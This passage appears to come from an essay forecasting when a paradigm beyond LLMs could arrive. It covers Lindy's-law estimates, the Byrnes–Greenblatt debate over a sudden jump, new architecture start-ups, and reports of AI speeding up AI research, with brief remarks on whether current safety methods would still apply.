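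A respondent with any of these doubts could have joined the AAAI's 76%. If the majority meant the first, they have largely been proved right, since the leading systems of 2026 depend on reasoning training and tools as well as scale. Only the third doubt would make them sceptics about deep learning, and the poll doesn't show how many respondents had it in mind.

Hinton's position in 2020 shows how easily a survey could misclassify someone. Marcus quotes him as telling *MIT Technology Review* that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". In the same interview, Hinton said this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs, and gave the transformer as an example. He could have answered "unlikely" on the AAAI's survey without doubting deep learning.

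## If a new paradigm is needed, how soon could it arrive?

In Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander disputed the common view that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it must be far away. He gave a 25% chance of a discovery as important as the LLM within three years, and a 25% chance of one as important as deep learning within five. Many people who expect LLMs themselves to become AGI also think it will take about three to five years.

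### The calculation from Lindy's law

Alexander's estimate uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which the longer a book, custom or technology has lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. He gives the results without the formula, which is usually:

chance that a method of age a lasts at least s more years = a/(a + s)

The formula assumes only that today is a random moment in the method's life. A nine-year-old method will last at least nine more years only if today falls in the first half of its life, and the chance of that is one half. It will last at least 27 more only if today falls in the first quarter.

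The chance that a method is replaced within the next s years is therefore s/(a + s), where a is its present age in years. That chance is 25% over a period one third as long as the method's age, 50% over a period equal to its age, and 75% over a period three times its age.

| Method | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of replacement by | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (from 2017) | 9 years | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
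| Deep learning (from 2010) | 16 years | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

The formula leaves a lot of probability on very long waits. It gives the transformer a 10% chance of lasting another 81 years.

Alexander regards these dates as an upper bound. The easiest discoveries in a field come first, but growing fields attract more researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel out. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems are starting to do research too.

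### Problems with the calculation

The estimate depends heavily on the starting date. Deep learning's age of 16 years assumes that it began in 2010. Counting from AlexNet in 2012 moves the 25% point slightly closer, to less than five years from now. Counting from the revival of backpropagation in 1986 moves it to 13 years from now, and counting from the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, which is also on Alexander's list of landmarks, moves it to almost 20. The best starting date for predicting when a method will lose its lead is probably the date it took the lead, which favours 2012.

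The formula also uses no information about AI except that one date, so it would give the same result for any nine-year-old technology, including one that had stopped improving. As a check, if changes of method continued at the historical rate of three to five in 55 years, the chance of one in the next decade would be 42–60%, compared with 38% under Lindy's law. These estimates are close enough that the choice of formula matters less than the definition of a change.

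A more serious problem is that losing the lead is a different event from the arrival of AGI. A cheaper architecture could replace the transformer without doing anything new. AGI might also need two discoveries of that size instead of one. Suppose such discoveries arrive at random, at a constant but unknown rate, which is one way to derive Lindy's formula. Then:

chance of at least two within s years = (s/(a + s))²

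For the transformer, the 25% point moves from three years to nine, and the 50% point from nine years to about 22.

Alexander's argument shows that "AGI needs a new paradigm" doesn't imply "AGI is decades away", but it is weaker as a forecast. The formula it uses leaves a one-in-four chance that transformers will still lead in 2053, so it gives no strong reason to expect a successor soon.

### Longer estimates

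Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, wrote in 2022 that a paradigm in AI lasts 10 to 30 years. He argued, much as Alexander did, that human-level AI could still arrive within his lifetime even if deep learning turned out to be a fad. If paradigms end at random after an average of 10 to 30 years, the chance of a new one in the next decade is between 28% and 63%. If instead every paradigm lasted 10 to 30 years, deep learning would lose its lead by 2042.

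Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AGI is to arrive in a given period, whatever the method. He treats each year of serious research as an attempt that may succeed. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, an appendix to his 2021 report, estimates the chance of success in the first year by comparing AGI with other ambitious goals and developments in science and technology, such as the periodic table, antibiotics, the Moon landing and the spread of steam engines. Its examples took 78 years on average, which suggests a first-year chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50.

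The examples are all successes, however, and AGI might turn out more like the failures that nobody lists. Mainly for this reason, Davidson also gives a conservative figure of 1 in 300. If the first-year chance is 1 in m, then:

chance of success within N years = N/(N + m − 1)

The last column below applies the same model to the 70 years since researchers founded the field in 1956.

| First-year chance | Within 30 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | In the next 10 years, after 70 without AGI |
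|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 38% | 51% | 67% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 33% | 50% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 9% | 14% | 25% | 3% |

This is Lindy's law again, with m − 1 years added to the age. It gives much lower chances than Alexander's version because it counts every year of the search for AGI as an equal failure, 1965 as much as 2025. By design, it leaves out how close researchers seem to be. Other parts of Davidson's report count research effort or computing power instead of years, which gives recent progress more weight. The percentages in the table are starting estimates, made before considering what AI can do, and by 2026 there is a lot of evidence about that.

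The most pessimistic estimate comes from a sceptic who debated the question with Steven Byrnes in 2025 and put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. The sceptic argued that a better paradigm than LLMs would come eventually, but that even if someone discovered it soon, it was extremely unlikely to lead to working AGI in that time. Funding for unusual ideas is scarce, and their advocates are cautious about timing. LeCun said in 2024 that his research plan would need "at least a decade and probably much more".

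Byrnes replied that LLMs went in seven years from an idea in one or two little-known papers to attracting hundreds of billions of dollars and winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have sounded absurd as a prediction in 2018. The sceptic answered, fairly, that those seven years had produced a lot of progress but not AGI. Byrnes also said that the right idea may have been in development for decades already, unnoticed because it doesn't yet do anything impressive. He said he wouldn't have objected to a figure under 20%.

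The sceptic's 0.1% looks too low even to someone who doubts LLMs. It leaves almost no room for being wrong about how the technology will develop, and part of the evidence for it no longer holds. A few months after the sceptic cited ARC-AGI-2 as a test that LLMs could not pass, one largely passed it.

### How long from invention to dominance?

A new method also needs time to spread. Earlier delays varied enormously, and the dates are again partly a matter of choice.

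| Method | Invention | Dominance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 (mathematics) or 1986 (popular use) | 2012, with AlexNet | 42 or 26 years |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2018 on language benchmarks, 2022 in products with ChatGPT | 1 or 5 years |
| Reasoning training | 2022 (early experiments) or 2024 (o1) | 2025, when most leading developers had a reasoning model | About 3 years or 1 |

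In one of the early experiments in the last row, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford trained a language model on its own written explanations, using only those that had led to correct answers.

The delays get shorter down the table, but the changes also get smaller. Reasoning training could use existing models, chips and software, whereas nearly everything backpropagation needed had yet to be developed. The table can't show how much of the drop in delay came from the later date and how much from the easier task.

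Alexander argues that the next delay will be short because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, which companies have now done. The growth in training computation supports his argument. Google's original transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations in training and GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³, over 10,000 times as many. In 2017 nobody would have risked GPT-3's budget on an untested design. By one 2025 estimate, a run of that size costs about $200,000, which a small start-up could afford, and uses roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime.

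Plentiful computing power would help less with other causes of delay. In 1989 LeCun's group lacked techniques as well as faster computers. A design that runs badly on graphics chips might be held up for years by a lack of suitable hardware. An agent that learns from real customers or real objects can't gather a year's experience in a week unless many copies pool what they learn.

A delay of one to five years seems a reasonable guess for a change within deep learning. Adding it to Alexander's 25% point for the transformer gives a date between 2030 and 2034. For a change beyond deep learning, the only comparable delay in the table is backpropagation's, which is little help because the world of 1986 was so different.

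Alexander expects an even quicker recovery if LLMs stall. He imagines a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals until one works, after which progress resumes at the old rate. For that to happen, a good proposal must already exist, and its advantage must be visible in a test that companies are willing to pay for.

### Byrnes's sudden jump

Byrnes expects the next paradigm to arrive much more abruptly than this. He believes human intelligence relies on a fairly simple learning algorithm that LLMs don't have. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million similar units and learns everything from language to how to run a company. Whatever the algorithm is, its design fits in the human genome.

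In Byrnes's 2025 scenario, someone finds an algorithm of this kind after years of obscure work on small models. It needs about a thousandth of the training compute used for LLMs in 2022, so a single gaming graphics card might be enough. He guesses that once the method is clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would take at most 30 person-years of research. This would take no more than two calendar years, and might take almost no time if one training run reached both stages.

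The suddenness comes from how the two kinds of system learn. An LLM gains a great deal of ability early by imitating human text. Byrnes's future system would have to learn everything for itself, as AlphaZero did in board games, so for a long time an LLM would be better at anything it could do. By the time it overtook LLMs, it would have solved nearly all the hard problems. More speed, more memory and more copies would then take it beyond human ability.

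Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thinks this skips several stages. A weak version of a new method normally comes before a strong one, and developers would combine the weak version with LLMs and run it on their largest computers instead of waiting. Greenblatt expects someone to train a less efficient system on a huge cluster, one that could automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also doubts that simple ideas develop quickly. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but those ideas took years to develop.

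Byrnes and Greenblatt both draw on Go. During one training run, a version of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours. That resembles Byrnes's scenario, but Greenblatt points out that Go programs as a whole took many years to pass through the human range. He estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much compute to go from skilled amateur to far beyond any human. He expects each tenfold increase in compute to bring a smaller gain for AI systems that match top human experts than it did for AlphaZero. At that rate, an equivalent improvement would take roughly 40,000 times as much compute.

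Byrnes replied by comparing LLMs to the older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt noted that this comparison weakens Byrnes's case, because it implies that LLMs will do a large share of human work before the new method appears, and that the new method will use vast computing resources.

Another participant in the debate argued from evolution that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements, perhaps 20, each useful without the rest, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps straight away. On this view, researchers who found a few of them would have a somewhat better AI, and finding the others could take a long time. Byrnes replied that a component can be useful to an animal without letting a machine do anything that LLMs can't.

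AlexNet suggests a speed between the two. Its ideas were decades old, and most computer vision researchers ignored them until it won the ImageNet competition, much as Byrnes describes. But neural networks then took about three more years to make fewer errors than a trained person on ImageNet, and most of a decade to take over other fields. Byrnes expects comparable progress across every kind of intellectual work to take at most two years. His view is also hard to test in advance, because he expects the crucial research to look unimportant until shortly before it succeeds.

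Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance to an extreme version of the scenario, in which a small team with few chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gave a 10% chance to the broader possibility that, before AI could fully automate AI research, a sudden jump would deliver at least two years' worth of ordinary progress. If AGI comes before 2035, he thought LLMs, including LLMs with further training, were about 65% likely to be the main method, though he could imagine revising that estimate to anywhere between 30% and 90%.

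### Would today's safety work still apply?

If Byrnes is right, most current safety research addresses the lesser problem. Methods for controlling LLMs might not transfer to a system that learns differently. Testing before release would also be less informative, because a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during the test and work it out a month later. Governments that monitor large data centres could miss the important project, since tens of thousands of people would have enough computing power to carry it out.

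Byrnes also doubts that AI could help with the safety research in time, because he thinks any system of the new kind that was good enough to help could more easily invent superintelligence than make it safe. He therefore wants researchers to study brain-like learning now, while it still looks irrelevant. He also warns that campaigns against LLMs can backfire, since people working on more powerful alternatives can present themselves as allies.

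More existing work would remain useful if Greenblatt is right. He says that most of his research assumes only that AI systems are trainable and that progress is relatively gradual. If weak versions of a new paradigm come first, researchers can test their existing methods on them and fix the ones that fail. Alexander's view makes safety work urgent, because if the next paradigm starts where LLMs stop, its first systems will already be very capable. But his view doesn't indicate which techniques would still work.

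When to begin preparing is a separate question from when AGI will arrive, as the sceptic who debated Byrnes insisted, but a long wait would change which preparations make sense. Techniques that depend on the details of transformers would still reduce the risks from LLMs, but research on how to test any learning system would be more likely to remain useful after a shift beyond deep learning.

### Companies looking for something else

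Alexander expects the leading companies to stay with LLMs as long as scaling works, but some of their former staff are looking for alternatives. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow* reports that a growing number of researchers see LLMs as a dead end and want new architectures.

The founders of Core Automation helped build the methods they now consider insufficient. Jerry Tworek worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and in 2024 believed that enough of it might produce AGI by 2025. Rohan Anil helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Tworek saw test scores climb faster than usefulness outside the laboratory, and concluded that the models' basic weakness was that they stop learning after release.

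Tworek considers both long prompts and further training inadequate. He wants to build the ability to learn into the architecture, so that the system itself selects what to keep from new experience.

Anil also criticizes the models' limited depth, the same limit on steps per pass that Byrnes pointed out. He regards written-out reasoning as a patch for this defect, and a slow one because the model produces one token at a time. An architecture that did more of this work internally could be faster, but it would leave less written reasoning for safety monitors to read.

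The founders don't insist on abandoning the transformer completely, and they want any new design to run efficiently on real hardware. That points to a change within deep learning. Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed's company, also points to such a change. Ndea, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2025, goes further by pursuing program synthesis guided by deep learning. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has raised about $3 billion but hasn't disclosed its method.

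These companies weaken the argument that a better method would be held back by a lack of money, as neural networks were in the 1990s, though they aren't evidence that such a method exists. Experienced people founded several of them for good reasons, but Tworek also had good reasons for expecting AGI in 2025. Most of their known approaches stay close to deep learning, so the money should do more to speed up a new architecture than a change beyond deep learning.

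### AI systems that do AI research

All the estimates based on history assume that people do the research. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that this is changing at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI assistance had probably caused most of the acceleration.

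The public can check only part of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

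Many experts had expected less. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Doubling overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Better methods are only one source of progress, since training compute also grows, so methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

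speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour × speed-up in experiment compute)

With no extra growth in experiment compute, speeding up methods two- to threefold needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, raises that to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to holding experiment compute fixed, because a company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a similar formula from Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this formula, doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. After accounting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli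 puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. That would make METR's explanation of the acceleration wrong, but would not affect its finding that progress has sped up.

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) covers how OpenAI's researchers use coding agents. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded in 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

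### Refining deep learning or replacing it?

If the search for new paradigms also ran at twice its old speed, Alexander's median wait for a successor to the transformer would fall from nine years to four and a half. The November findings don't establish that this search has sped up so much. METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and OpenAI's agents are best at checks that are part of running the existing method. An agent can find out within hours whether a change makes training 2% cheaper, but it has no quick way to test whether a strange new learning algorithm will be important in five years.

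Automated research could entrench deep learning. If agents keep whatever scores best in small experiments, they will reject any design whose advantage appears only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the transformer's advantage mostly appeared only at large scale. Faster refinement of deep learning also raises the standard that a new paradigm has to beat.

On the other hand, AI agents can cheaply build prototypes of neglected ideas, including ideas that ambitious graduate students would avoid as too risky for their careers. This removes an old obstacle, since neural networks were delayed by decades partly because nobody would fund the many failed prototypes needed to reach a good one. The year's mathematical proofs also show that AI can do more than make small adjustments, though those systems had a proof checker that immediately confirmed when a proof was correct.

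How much AI agents speed up the search will probably depend on how much computing power the experiments need. If Byrnes is right that the next paradigm needs very little, thousands of agents could test candidates in parallel, and the search could go quickly. If a successor shows its value only in very large training runs, ten times as many ideas would mostly lengthen the queue for the same machines. Byrnes expects LLMs to remain research tools, like search engines and programming libraries, partly because he thinks imitation can't teach a system to keep learning.

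As a historical test, researchers could train a model only on text from before 2017, give it the problem of translating long sentences and a realistic computing budget, and see whether it invents something like the transformer. Success would suggest that AI can find at least a new architecture within deep learning. If it produced only better LSTMs, the acceleration that METR measured would be a poor guide to when the next paradigm will arrive.
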